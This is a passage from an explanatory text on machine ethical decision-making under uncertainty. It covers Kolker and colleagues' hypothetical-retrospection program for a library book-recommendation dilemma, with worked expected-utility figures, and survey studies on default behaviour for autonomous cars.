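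Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, programmed the procedure for an imaginary university library. A student asks for help on the night before a test. The system can see that all the other students borrowed the same book, but recommending it would misuse their data. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out.

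The program compares every possible result of one action with every possible result of the other. A result counts against its action if the other result is better and the other action had at least as high an expected utility beforehand. For example, if the system ignores the book and the student fails, the failure counts against ignoring it, because recommending the book could have led to a pass and gave a better chance of one (0.54 instead of 0.30). If the system recommends the book and the student still fails, the failure does not count against recommending it, because ignoring the book gave a lower chance of a pass. The program selects the action with the highest total probability of results that do not count against it.

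The program recommends the book when a pass is worth 1 and discovery by the other students is worth −1. When discovery is worth −5, it ignores the book, because the expected utilities are 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 for recommending and 0.30 for ignoring. A 4% chance of discovery instead of 5% would reverse that choice. When utility is the only consideration and everything is on one scale, the program always picks the action with the higher expected utility. It adds an explanation, but it is just as sensitive to errors in the probabilities as a rule that only maximizes expected utility.

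The program can behave differently when Kolker and colleagues add other considerations. With a rule against misusing data, every result of recommending the book is open to objection, so the program ignores the book. It also ignores the book if they put discovery in a higher class of harm, which outweighs any number of passes, even if the chance of discovery is one in a million. They acknowledge this problem with remote probabilities. They wrote out the possible results by hand and have left automatic planning for future work.

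The program accepts words as well as numbers, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. On this scale, "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" means 2% to 12%. The 5% chance of discovery falls under "almost certainly not". With discovery at −5, the expected utility of recommending the book could then be anywhere from 0.44 to −0.06, so the words are too imprecise to show whether recommending the book is better than ignoring it. They would be no use for the braking example, because even 2%, the lowest of these probabilities, is four times the threshold.

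### What people accept when the probabilities are unknown

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two psychological studies, with 1,638 participants in total, of how the public judges such choices. Participants judged which behaviour is morally acceptable in a critical traffic situation, both when the probabilities are known and when they are unknown. They also judged a car's behaviour after it had harmed someone. The paper's full title reports a preference for defaults.

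A default is a response fixed in advance, such as braking rather than swerving, which Hölzer proposes for cars. A car can follow a default without estimating how dangerous each alternative is, so it can still use one when nobody has a usable probability. But when the estimates are good, following a default can be more dangerous than using them. If braking leaves a 3% chance of a collision and swerving a 1% chance of an equally harmful one, a car that always brakes triples the risk.

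Nyholm gives several reasons to be cautious about using surveys to decide how cars should behave. Most people have little experience of driverless cars, and researchers often don't ask them to justify their answers. People's preferences can also be inconsistent. In other research, many participants wanted everyone else's car to minimise total harm but their own car to protect them. A preference for defaults may partly be omission bias, if people see braking as less of an intervention than swerving. The preference is better justified where other road users can predict braking more easily than swerving. Designers could reasonably use the finding to choose what a car does when it has no usable estimate, but it gives them little reason to ignore a good estimate.
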